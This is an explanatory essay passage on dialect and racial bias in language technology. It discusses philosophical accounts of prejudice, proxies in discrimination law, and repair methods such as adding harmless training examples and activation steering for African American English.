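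In the home healthcare study described earlier, one speech transcription system made far more errors for Black patients than for white ones. These errors matter because a lost word may be a symptom, and patients rarely choose the software or check the transcript. Ginjala and colleagues found that models differ greatly in their error rates for Black speakers, so a clinic could choose a more accurate model. It could also have a nurse take notes. If the gap remains after an auditor has allowed for recording quality, Black patients have a strong complaint against a clinic that relies on such transcripts. Black speakers would have a weaker complaint against a hobbyist who used the same software to caption videos and corrected the captions by hand.

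A toxicity filter can hurt people by removing harmless posts or by leaving toxic ones up, so a lower false positive rate is not automatically an improvement. Once speakers of the minority dialect have relabeled a sample, the auditor can check whether removals are correct equally often in both dialects. If they are not, different base rates of toxicity do not excuse the gap in error rates. If they are, the complaint is weaker, but wrongful removal may still harm the minority more, which would justify a higher cut-off for removal. A quick appeal to a human moderator reduces the harm if the moderator understands the dialect. Without such an appeal, people who repeatedly lose harmless posts may stop writing.

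Suppose a phone's keyboard underlines "finna" and offers "final" instead. A complaint about this would be small, but the company would have no good answer to it. Each error takes the writer only a second to deal with, anyone can turn the feature off, and some users want help with SAE when they apply for a job. But the error may recur every day, it marks an ordinary word of the dialect as a mistake, and the company could fix it at almost no cost by adding the word to a dictionary. The complaint would become serious if a school began to grade essays by the number of underlined words, even if the software stayed the same.

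### Saying who is harmed and why it is wrong

*Language (Technology) Is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says that researchers who call a language system biased should state whom it harms, how it harms them and why that is wrong. For example, a critic of a site's content filter might write, "The filter removes 15% of the harmless posts written in this minority dialect, three times the rate for other harmless posts. This shuts the dialect's writers out of public discussion, and it is wrong because the site could install an equally effective filter without the gap." Writing only that the filter "is biased against the minority dialect" would not be enough. The site's owner can respond to each part of the fuller claim, perhaps by disputing the labels that mark the posts as harmless, showing that writers can restore their posts within minutes, or explaining why the other filter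 would not work on this site.

Researchers often don't explain why the bias they study is wrong. Schulz and colleagues found 207 papers on discrimination by language technology in a major archive of the field's publications for 2022, and read a random sample of 50. Only 22 tried to explain their moral claims. One paper, for example, presented a measure of "harmful stereotypes" without saying what was wrong with them. Half the sample cited non-technical work on the subject, and all but one of the papers had a technical fix or a measurement of bias as their main contribution. Blodgett and colleagues had reported similar results for papers published up to 2019, so their demand for such explanations seems to have had little effect by 2022.

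Schulz and colleagues think the field's vocabulary is partly to blame, and propose making "injustice" the central term instead of "harm" or "bias". They point out that a bias need not wrong anyone, and that harm isn't enough for discrimination either, since a falling coconut harms the person it hits without wronging them. They also argue that discrimination doesn't require harm. Their example is the Kenyan workers who earned about $2 an hour for reading toxic text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. The job paid well by local standards, so it is hard to show that it harmed the workers economically, but Schulz and colleagues consider the arrangement unjust because it grew out of colonial exploitation.

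The example is less decisive than Schulz and colleagues suggest. Someone could argue that the workers were harmed because they earned less than they would have on fair terms, and the texts may also have harmed them psychologically. The proposed replacement also needs explaining. They adopt the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account, on which a social structure is unjust if it distorts people's understanding of what is valuable or organizes them in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong". That definition uses two of the words it was supposed to clarify or replace.

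Schulz and colleagues' strongest point is that "bias" and "harm" direct attention to what happens between a system and its user. A researcher who looks only there will miss police using an accurate transcriber for surveillance, and the workers who labeled the training data. But "injustice" is a judgment, and an auditor who starts with it still has to measure a difference and show how it hurts people. Schulz and colleagues keep "harm" for the damage people suffer and still consider "bias" useful, so long as nobody treats a measured bias as proof of a wrong.

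## Whether a bias nobody intended can be prejudice

The owner of the uneven filter might concede that it wrongs people who write in the minority dialect but still object to the word "prejudice". The owner could argue that prejudice is an attitude, and that a filter with no ill will, built by engineers who meant no harm, can be called prejudiced only figuratively, as a winter can be called cruel. Caliskan and colleagues' 2016 draft avoided this objection by defining prejudice through its harmful consequences, but anyone who uses the word in its ordinary sense has to answer it. The answer depends on what makes a person prejudiced, which philosophers disagree about.

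### Ill will and disregard

*Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis* (Garcia, 2018) gives the owner the strongest support. On Garcia's account, racial discrimination is wrongful when it comes from someone's racist attitudes. To discriminate, a person must notice a difference between people and treat some of them worse because of it. Rules and systems can't do that, so calling them discriminatory is at best an indirect way of talking about the people who made or kept them. Garcia readily accepts that this means there is no indirect racial discrimination.

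Much of the argument depends on whether "because" refers to a cause or a reason. A match lights because someone strikes it, but the striking is not the match's reason for lighting. Similarly, a filter may remove a post because the writer left out "is", although nobody meant to remove it for that reason. Garcia adds that, on a purely causal account, discrimination would be everywhere. An expensive country club, for example, would discriminate against poor people simply because they can't afford its fees.

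On this account, the filter isn't racist, but the company may be. Garcia counts cold indifference, along with hatred, as a form of racial disregard, and allows that people may show it when they go ahead with something they expect to harm a disadvantaged group. One way to test for it is to ask what the company would have done if the 15% error rate had fallen on the majority dialect. If it would have fixed the filter within a day, its tolerance of the actual disparity looks like disregard for the minority's writers. If it would still have done nothing, it is careless with everyone, and it would be wrong to call it racist.

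Shelby objects that it is hard to identify racist attitudes without referring to racist beliefs, and that Garcia's account can't explain how people without hatred or ill will become complicit in racial oppression. Shelby prefers to treat racism as an ideology, focusing on racist beliefs and their social consequences. This makes the training text more important, since an ideology can persist in what a society has written. But the theory is still about people's beliefs, and a filter probably doesn't have beliefs.

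### Resistance to evidence

Other accounts locate the fault in how a prejudiced person handles evidence. The psychologist Gordon Allport held in 1954 that a mistaken prejudgment becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge fails to reverse it. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) defends this tradition, whose best-known recent member is the philosopher Miranda Fricker. She illustrates it with a case invented by Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community, believing that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thought. The men he knows agree, and he has never met a woman who pursues it, so he has made an honest mistake. He then goes to university and studies with women who are plainly good at abstract thought. If he still holds his belief, Fricker says, it is irrational and a prejudice.

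A filter in use has fixed parameters, so even a million harmless posts in the minority dialect will not change how it scores the next one. It therefore seems completely resistant to new evidence, which is Allport's test for prejudice. But it has not mishandled the evidence, because it does not learn from the posts it scores. If its makers retrain it on correctly labeled posts, its scores may well change more readily than most people's opinions.

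The test fits the makers better. As long as they check the filter only against labels from annotators who don't know the dialect, it will keep appearing to work, and they are like Solomon in his village. Once speakers of the dialect have relabeled a sample, the makers have evidence that could correct them, as Solomon does at the university.

In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby argues that Solomon could keep his belief even there without any error in reasoning. A stereotype is usually a generalization that allows exceptions, like "ducks lay eggs", which people accept although male ducks don't. If Solomon thinks that women are *typically* less able than men, he will expect to find the exceptions at a university.

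Solomon would have to change his mind only slightly after meeting able women at a university. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he is 90% sure of his stereotype and 10% sure that the sexes are equally able. Because universities select for ability, he expects 90% of the women there to be good at abstract thought if the stereotype is true, and 95% if it is false. Each able woman he meets there therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the stereotype by 0.90/0.95. After ten such meetings, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1, and he is still 84% sure. If he instead met women at random, and expected 25% of them to be able if the stereotype is true and 50% if it is false, meeting a single able woman would lower his confidence to 82%.

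Begby grants that Solomon could look for better evidence. But most of us don't investigate our own stereotypes either, such as the one that used-car salesmen are dishonest. Begby also thinks that we can't generally blame children for believing what their elders tell them, which is how many prejudices begin.

If this is right, a belief can be a prejudice even if it was acquired innocently, and the owner can no longer argue that nobody did anything wrong while the filter was learning. A language model, like a child, first learns about social groups from what other people have said. The owner can still reply that the filter, unlike Solomon, doesn't believe anything.

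Vinten's answer to Begby uses a distinction by M. Giulia Napolitano. "American barns are red" means only that many of them are. "Sea turtles are long-lived" describes the nature of sea turtles, and is true even though many of them die young. Napolitano argues that prejudices resemble the claim about turtles. If Solomon thinks women are less able *by nature*, he has to consider evidence about causes as well as the number of able women he meets. At university he will learn how long institutions excluded women, and he will have trouble explaining away every able woman as a special case. This makes his belief harder to defend but, as Napolitano admits, does not prove that a prejudice can never be rational.

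The same distinction helps the filter's owner. A link between a dialect and the word "aggressive" reflects the fact that the two have tended to go together, and nothing obvious in the filter corresponds to a further claim about what the speakers are like by nature.

Vinten also objects that Begby's definition includes too much. In a 2021 book, Begby defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, so thinking badly of neo-Nazis seems to count as a prejudice. Begby's article avoids this result by requiring the stereotype to be false. Someone who applies the article's definition to a model therefore has to show that what the model has learned about a group is false as well as negative.

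Of the accounts considered here, *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* (Munton, 2021) fits a language model most easily. Munton argues that some prejudice consists entirely in which information comes to mind most readily. Someone can be prejudiced against a group if their thinking is unduly organized around that category, even if they have no hostile belief or feeling and the information is accurate. A matched-guise test measures something similar when it finds that "lazy" becomes more probable after a text in AAE. However, Munton is describing a subject to whom information is more or less accessible, and one thing the owner disputes is whether a model is such a subject.

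### Bias with no stereotype written down

A more technical version of the objection is that the filter's code contains no sentence like "speakers of this dialect are aggressive." Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, replies that the minds of biased people may not contain such a sentence either.

Johnson's example is a program called k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a new case by finding the k most similar cases in its training data and choosing the most common label among them. Given the lengths and widths of some skis and snowboards, it will sort new ones quite well. Suppose an engineer instead gives it people's ages and whether each person is good with computers. A new person is 70, and the five people closest in age are 66, 68, 71, 73 and 74. If four of those five are bad with computers, the program predicts that the new person will be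 too. It has only measured distances and counted labels, as it did with the skis. The stereotype about old people is in the arrangement of the data, and the program behaves as if it contained a rule that nobody wrote. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

Johnson suggests that a person's mind might work the same way. An academic who sincerely denies that old people are bad with computers might still assume that her elderly colleague Jan needs help joining a video interview, because she compares Jan with people she remembers. She would then be biased even though her mind contains no stereotype, and it would be arbitrary to excuse the program because its code contains none.

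The argument shows that a bias doesn't need an explicit stereotype, provided that human minds can work this way. Johnson offers this as a possibility, without evidence that they do. The argument also doesn't establish prejudice, because Johnson uses "bias" as a neutral word that applies to the skis as much as to Jan. Johnson leaves open that human biases might essentially involve feelings, which a program may be unable to have, and that theories of blame might give reasons to treat people and programs differently. Garcia could accept the whole argument and still deny that the program is prejudiced.

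### When a dialect stands in for a group

Another colleague never thinks about Jan's age. He knows that Jan trusts Fox News, whose viewers have a median age of about 65, and concludes from this that Jan is bad with computers. Johnson calls such a feature a proxy. Proxies explain why hiding race or age from a model often achieves little. If race helps to predict the answer and the developers remove it, the next most useful feature will be one that correlates with race, such as a postal code.

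But many things correlate with race, and it would be odd to count them all as stand-ins for it. In a later paper, *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), Johnson asks what makes the connection meaningful. In *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), Hellman groups the answers by whether they rely on statistics, history or intentions.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but the insurer's model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only by indicating the disease. Under this definition, postal codes are not proxies for race in lending, because they also reflect wealth and income, which would help predict repayment even among borrowers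 of the same race.

On Johnson's historical account, a feature is a proxy for a group if past discrimination against that group set off a chain of causes that led to the feature picking out the people it does when a decision-maker uses it. Postal codes plausibly qualify, given the history of housing, and they could qualify even if they no longer correlated with race. The Facebook group probably does not, as Hellman points out, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society.

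On the third view, a feature is a proxy only if someone uses it to select for the trait. Hellman finds this view in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a US Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs. About 98% of the veterans were men, but the Court did not count the preference as sex discrimination, because the legislature had not adopted it in order to exclude women.

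The accounts disagree about whether the uneven filter uses dialect as a proxy for race. Suppose annotators labeled 30% of posts in the minority dialect offensive and 10% of other posts, regardless of the writer's race. Dialect then predicts the label just as well among writers of the same race, so on the statistical account it is not a proxy for race. On the intentional account it isn't one either, unless someone chose it to target the group. On Johnson's account, the answer depends on why annotators label the dialect offensive more often. If they hear it as aggressive because of a long history of contempt for its speakers, it is a proxy, even though no engineer at the company knew or cared who the writers were.

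Hellman doubts that the concept of a proxy can settle such cases by itself. Calling a feature a proxy for race means claiming that we should treat using it as if it were using race, and whether we should depends on what discrimination is and why race has special protection. Hellman also mentions that a feature may partly constitute the protected trait, which seems a real possibility for dialect. If speaking AAE is part of belonging to a community, a filter that penalizes AAE is penalizing something closer to membership than a postal code is.

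### Whether the algorithm or only the data can be biased

A different defense blames the data. In 2020 an image-sharpening program turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented that such systems "are biased when data is biased". Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a paper posted online in 2025, argues that algorithms themselves can be biased too. (The title was a slogan of British students protesting against an algorithm that had set their exam grades.)

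Stinson argues that the word "algorithm" refers to too many different things. This is a reply to critics who often call the idea of a biased algorithm a category mistake, because algorithms are mathematics and mathematics has no politics. The word's uses range from "2 + 2 = 4", which no one thinks is biased, to a police force's whole system for recognizing faces, which hardly anyone denies could be. The interesting cases lie between these, where an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task.

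Stinson's example is alphabetical order, which is a fair way to arrange lines at a conference desk. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes and then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for their classes to start. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have prevented the delay.

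The same thing can happen in a filter whose labels are all correct. Suppose its developers must choose between two versions, one that wrongly removes 5% of harmless majority posts and 15% of harmless minority posts, and another that wrongly removes 7% of each. With 9,000 harmless majority posts and 1,000 harmless minority posts, the first makes 600 errors and the second makes 700. Developers who want the fewest total errors will choose the first, while those who want the lowest error rate for the worse-served group will choose the second. Stinson singles out maximizing average accuracy because it tends to favor the majority.

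LeCun's side could still blame the mixture of data, because if the developers had used equal numbers of posts in each dialect, the rule of minimizing total errors would have led them to choose the second version. But the original mixture was accurate, and changing it gives minority posts more weight. It seems to matter little whether we call that correcting the data or correcting the rule, except that "the data was biased" wrongly suggests that someone collected it badly.

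Stinson's conclusion is about bias in the sense of a systematically unfair outcome, whatever the algorithm's designers intended. Stinson goes further and calls an algorithm oppressive if it is the product of an oppressive system, is biased in the same direction, and helps keep that system going. One example is the British grading algorithm, which could not give a student the top grade if nobody at the student's school had ever earned it, and so held back talented students at schools with poor results. None of this requires the algorithm to have an attitude, so someone who thinks prejudice is an attitude can agree with Stinson throughout.

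### Three separate verdicts

In this objection, the owner conflates three claims that each need their own evidence: that the filter's output wrongs someone, that the filter is prejudiced, and that a person is to blame.

Someone can be wronged without anyone being to blame. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a post for a Cardiff University blog, Begby argues that whether discrimination has wronged you depends on what rights you have, and your rights don't generally depend on what other people knew. People who blamelessly cause harm may still have a duty to reverse it or pay compensation. Begby adds that the urge to blame can hurt victims, because they then have to prove that the people who wronged them should have known better. A writer whose harmless posts keep disappearing can therefore ask the site to restore them without making any claim about the engineers' characters or whether the filter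 has a mind.

Whether the filter is prejudiced depends on what prejudice requires. If it requires ill will or irrationality, calling the filter prejudiced is a metaphor. If an innocently acquired false stereotype is enough, or a tendency for certain associations to come up too readily, the word could be nearly literal for a model that has absorbed a stereotype. It would be misleading for a model whose errors come only from neglect of a dialect, so an auditor who wants to call a filter prejudiced should have evidence of a stereotype, such as a failed matched-guise test.

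This verdict has some practical use, because a model's negative stereotype about a dialect's speakers may also affect its rankings if the company uses the same model to rank job applicants. But a writer who wants a post restored doesn't need the verdict.

Blame depends on what people knew, or should have known. Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper on predicting "criminality" from photographs of faces. The researchers apparently foresaw no harm, although the history of such attempts was easy to find.

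Suppose the company installs the uneven filter in January without testing it on any minority dialect. If nobody could reasonably have expected a problem, the company has made an innocent mistake. That excuse is weak for a company whose business is building filters, because researchers have published evidence of the problem since at least 2019.

In March an auditor reports false positive rates of 5% and 15%. The filter has not changed, and its errors wrong the same people as before, but the company can no longer call the disparity merely unintended, because it now chooses to accept the extra removals. If the dialect's writers publish 1,000 harmless posts a week, the filter removes about 100 more of them each week than it would at a 5% rate. Taking three weeks to test a repair may be reasonable, but doing nothing for a year is reckless, and Garcia would look for disregard in that kind of conduct.

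Knowing about a bias can't be the only thing that makes a company responsible for it, because companies would then have a reason not to measure bias. As Begby says, ignorance excuses people only if they are not at fault for being ignorant. A manager who cancels an audit because they fear the results is at fault for their ignorance.

Some people in the company may also be more to blame than others. An annotator who misread a dialect that nobody had explained to them may be blameless, while an executive who read the audit and did nothing about it is not. Stinson describes how the trustees of Stanford Hospital blamed "the algorithm" when the first round of vaccinations left out junior doctors who treated COVID-19 patients but included senior staff who saw no patients. The fault may well have been in the algorithm, but we would still need to know who was responsible for it.

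### Intent and effect in law

American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Hellman explains that disparate treatment is much harder to justify. Lawyers elsewhere speak of direct and indirect discrimination, and generally distinguish the two less sharply.

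Even disparate treatment does not require prejudice. A bank that uses race to help predict who will repay a loan may not be hostile to anyone and may be reasoning correctly from its data, but the law still forbids it. The owner's claim that "the filter has no ill will" would therefore settle neither the legal question nor whether the filter wrongs anyone.

Proxies make the two categories hard to separate. In July 2025 the US Attorney General issued guidance for universities and other recipients of federal money. According to Hellman, the guidance treats neutral criteria that function as proxies as unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to help or hurt people because of a protected trait. That description would not cover a filter that penalizes a dialect by accident, but it might cover a policy that used a neutral criterion to help the dialect's speakers, if the policy's purpose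 was to favor a racial group.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach for EU law that puts less weight on motive. It would test whether an algorithm can use a proxy for a protected characteristic and whether it does. An algorithm that met both conditions could count as directly discriminatory, even if its developers had never thought about the group.

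## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

Suppose an auditor has shown that the uneven filter wrongs people who write in the minority dialect, and the company agrees to fix it. The right repair depends on the cause. If the cause is neglect, the company needs to add more of the dialect to the training data. If it is borrowed judgment, the company needs new labels from people who know the dialect. If it is an absorbed stereotype, the company needs to retrain or replace the language model that the filter runs on.

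A company that is unsure of the cause can try the cheaper repairs on a small scale. It could have speakers of the dialect relabel 500 training posts and, in a separate trial, add 500 new posts labeled by the original annotators. If only the relabeling reduces errors on a correctly labeled test set, the old labels were probably the cause.

Sometimes the right remedy is to not use the system at all, as with the transcriber for searching Black residents' phone calls. When the task is legitimate, a site can still stop automatic removals while it repairs the system, and send flagged posts to moderators who understand the dialect.

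### Adding harmless examples

In an experiment presented in 2018, Dixon and colleagues tested a repair of their toxicity model. The model is long obsolete, but the experiment's design is still worth copying. They trained the model on 127,820 labeled comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, about 640 contained the word and about 370 of those (58%) were toxic. The model could therefore reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity. "Homosexual" and "queer" had similar imbalances, but "atheist" did not.

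The researchers added harmless text containing the affected words until the toxic share for each word matched the share in the whole data set. By the figures above, "gay" alone would account for about 3,200 of the 4,620 additions. To save the cost of labeling, they took the text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 examples, and 99.5% were. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and adding only long passages might have done little to correct errors on short sentences such as "I am a gay man".

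They then trained three versions of the model ten times each. One used the original data, one added the chosen text, and one added the same amount of random text from Wikipedia articles, in case any extra data would have helped. To measure unevenness, they ran the models on artificial sentences containing different identity terms and computed

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the false positive rate on all the sentences and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences with the term t. They did the same for false negatives.

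| | Original data | Random text added | Chosen text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The chosen text reduced the differences in false positives by 29% and barely affected performance on ordinary comments. The random text did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the added text, not its amount. The totals for these differences are too large for a single model with about 50 terms, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 afterwards.

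This method is harder to apply to a dialect. Dixon and colleagues could list 51 identity terms and balance them one by one, but much of a dialect is grammar, which can't be balanced term by term. Wikipedia's articles are also in SAE, so harmless examples of AAE have to come from people who speak it.

### Measuring how often dialect changes a label

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) covers both measurement and repair for AAE. The researchers took tweets of at least ten words from the corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, which produced 17,479 triplets of original, translation and back-translation. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of them. The paper's headline figure of 91.3% for meaning is the share of examples on which all three speakers gave the same answer,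 not the share in which the meaning survived.

The back-translation addresses a weakness of matched pairs. If a model labels a tweet negative and its SAE version neutral, it may be responding to the dialect, or the translator may have changed the meaning. An earlier measure, dialect group invariance, is simply the share of pairs that receive the same label, so it mixes the two explanations. The researchers' conditional version is

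cDGI = Pr(y_AAE = y_SAE | y_AAE = y_back)

where each y is the label (positive, negative or neutral) that the model gives to the original, the SAE version or the back-translation. They compute it only for tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to the AAE speakers. The condition after the bar keeps only translation-stable tweets, meaning those for which the model gives both AAE versions the same label. Suppose that 100 tweets pass the naturalness check, and the model labels both AAE versions alike for 80 of them. If the SAE version also gets that label for 60 of the 80, the cDGI is 75%.

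The study tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The cDGI ranged from 0.866 for Gemma 3 to 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B, meaning that the sentiment label depended on whether the post was in AAE or SAE for 13% to 48% of translation-stable posts.

The upper end of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. Llama and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gave all three versions of a tweet the same label less than a third of the time, and often labeled the two AAE versions differently. Models this inconsistent might also label two SAE paraphrases differently, which the study did not test. The other four models were much more consistent, and their labels still depended on dialect for 13% to 21% of translation-stable posts.

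The cDGI also doesn't show which dialect gets the better label. The paper's appendix gives a hint: a small sentiment classifier that the researchers used to check the translations rated the SAE version more favorably than the original 2,154 times and less favorably 1,091 times. The translator could have caused some of this difference by softening the tweets, but a company that used such a classifier to monitor customers' moods would probably overestimate how unhappy its AAE-speaking customers were.

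The "correction" in the title refers to a different test. The researchers cut each tweet in two and asked the models which of two continuations best followed the opening. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole data set, four models usually chose the SAE continuation after an AAE opening. DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, whatever the opening. Only Gemma 3 favored the AAE continuation, choosing it 63.4% of the time.

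These choices depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. With one alternative method, all six models chose the AAE continuation more than half the time. The researchers explain that cruder cuts leave missing or repeated words where the SAE continuation joins the AAE opening, which can lead a model to reject it for reasons unrelated to dialect. They therefore rely more on the probability each model assigns to each continuation. By that measure, all six models, including Gemma 3, favored SAE even after an AAE opening. But nonstandard spellings are less probable in any context, so part of this preference may be for common spellings.

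### Steering a model towards the user's dialect

The researchers then tried to reduce the preference for SAE without retraining the models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every word (or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model is running. The procedure had four steps:

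1. The researchers ran each model on 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one. This gave the layer's "dialect direction".
2. To find the layers that mattered most, they took 1,200 sentences with AAE features and added random noise to the model's representation of the words carrying those features. They then restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and picked the four layers where this did most to make the AAE continuation more likely.
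3. At each of those layers, they added a small push to the activations of every word: h′ = h + βwv. Here h is the original activations, v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's share of the total effect in step 2, and β is the overall strength.
4. They chose β using 1,000 other pairs, then tested the result once on 2,000 pairs that they had not used before.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the average difference between dialects was (3, 4). This difference has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). With β = 0.8 and w = 0.5, steering adds 0.4 times the direction, or (0.24, 0.32).

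| Model | AAE choices after AAE openings, before | After steering | Rise in SAE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 56.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 50.1% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8% | 66.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 61.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 65.4% | 1.3% |

Steering raised the share of choices that matched the user's dialect by 18 to 24 points, but only to between 50.1% and 66.2%, so the models still often replaced that dialect. Light retraining on matching continuations raised the share by only 6 to 12 points, and putting worked examples in the prompt raised it by 5 to 10. Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent, as measured by cDGI, which rose from 0.77 to 0.87 for Phi-4 and from 0.74 to 0.78 for Phi-3.

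The last column shows the main side effect, a rise in perplexity on SAE text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, so the steered models predict SAE less well. The rise was small for five models but substantial for Phi-3, at 19.4%. Stronger steering would have done more damage. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation after an SAE opening only 68% of the time, compared with 89% without steering. At the settings the researchers chose, scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed by at most 2.5 points.

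The most convincing evidence is a blind comparison in which three AAE speakers judged steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings. The steered text matched the writer's dialect better in 73.0% of judgments, and the unsteered text did in 9.8%. The speakers found the AAE exaggerated in 5.1% of the steered texts and 35.2% of the unsteered ones. All three were members of the research team, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with outside judges.

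The study did not test whether steering changes what a model associates with people who write in AAE. A model could become more likely to continue a post in AAE and still rate its writer as lazy. Kondapally and colleagues targeted those judgments directly by training models to give the AAE version of a tweet the same score they gave the SAE version. If a model rates a writer's intelligence at 4 from the SAE tweet and 3 from the AAE one, the training raises the second score to 4. They also tried instructions in the prompt, which reduced the bias in most cases but gave inconsistent results between runs. The training treats the SAE score as correct, which is reasonable for intelligence but risky for toxicity if the translator has removed an insult.

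### Whether to remove the association or control its use

Removing an association can also destroy information. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes a language model's descriptive accuracy (how well it reflects the way people use language) from its normative correctness (how well it reflects the way they ought to use it). A model trained on sexist text may be sexist because it is accurate. If developers remove the sexism, they lose accurate and ethically useful information, such as evidence of how people talk about women, but if they leave it in, they risk perpetuating or amplifying it.

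One of their examples is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women, which may weaken a stereotype but also makes the real disparity harder to notice. Deery and Bailey doubt that search results are accurate enough for the dilemma to apply. How far developers should correct a system depends on its task. A speech recognizer has to transcribe a sexist remark faithfully so that listeners can hold the speaker to account, but a chatbot should never offer the same remark as its own opinion.

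The dilemma arises only if the bias results from accuracy, so it is little help to the owner of the uneven filter. A filter that rates "She happy" as abusive is wrong about the post, and correcting the error removes nothing a moderator needs. The dilemma is more serious for a general-purpose language model, which one customer might use to screen job applicants and another to study the history of prejudice.

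Deery and Bailey think it is often best to leave the model alone and control its outputs. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had given similar advice in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the draft of their *Science* paper. They wrote that prejudice "must be compensated for" because nobody can remove it entirely. They called removing associations "fairness through blindness" and warned that prejudice can return through proxies.

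Bryson (2016) also objected to removal on political grounds. Companies that edit the associations in software that writes for people may gradually change how everyone talks, and it is unclear who gave them that authority. The worry is fair, but it also applies to companies that write rules for a model's outputs, because they are choosing norms too. The better argument for rules is that outsiders can read them and object. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* quotes Narayanan as wanting "an explicit way" for machine learning to determine what is acceptable.

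Compensation works best when a bad output is easy to recognize. Since 2018, Google Translate has offered a choice of "he" or "she" when someone enters the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" on its own. But Deery and Bailey found that it still translated the second sentence of the Turkish for "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse." as "She is a nurse." The fix covered the isolated sentence, but the association between nursing and women still caused an error in a longer text, even though "brother" ruled out "she."

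A filter is harder to correct in this way because it outputs only a score, and nobody can tell from a score of 0.7 how much is due to the dialect. The company would have to detect the dialect and apply a higher cut-off to it. Suppose the detector recognizes 80% of the minority's posts, and the higher cut-off reduces the false positive rate on those posts from 15% to 5%. The rate for all the minority's posts would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. That is a big improvement, but more abuse in the dialect would get through, and the company would be guessing the background of everyone who posts.

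Compensation therefore makes most sense for models with many uses. A filter is used for one task, which never requires a link between a dialect and aggression, so its developers should try to remove that link through training. The draft warns that removing such links damages meaning, but Schmidt objects that the draft too easily equates meaning with closeness between word vectors.

### Repairs that mislead

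The simplest way to close a gap is to treat the better-served group worse. Raising the majority's false positive rate from 5% to 15% would close the uneven filter's gap, but the filter would wrongly remove another 900 majority posts a week and no fewer minority posts. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that standard methods of enforcing equality between groups tend to cause it. A repair that lowered the rates to 4% for the majority and 8% for the minority would leave both groups better off, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the filter that removes 15% of everyone's harmless posts. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) makes the same criticism of a measure that considers only relative performance, and adds that overall accuracy may hardly change if the groups that lose out are small.

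A remedy that makes results worse for the majority is levelling down only if the worse-served group gains nothing, which an auditor can check. Replacing the uneven filter with the even one is not levelling down, because it hurts the majority a little but helps the minority a great deal.

A score can also improve because the test changed. In their 2018 experiment, Dixon and colleagues measured bias with pinned AUC, which tests a model on a mixture of comments containing one identity term and comments from the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed how easily this measure misleads in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. When they deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay", an old model's score for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased. An auditor should therefore run the old and new systems on the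 same posts, and use posts that the developers did not have when they designed the repair.

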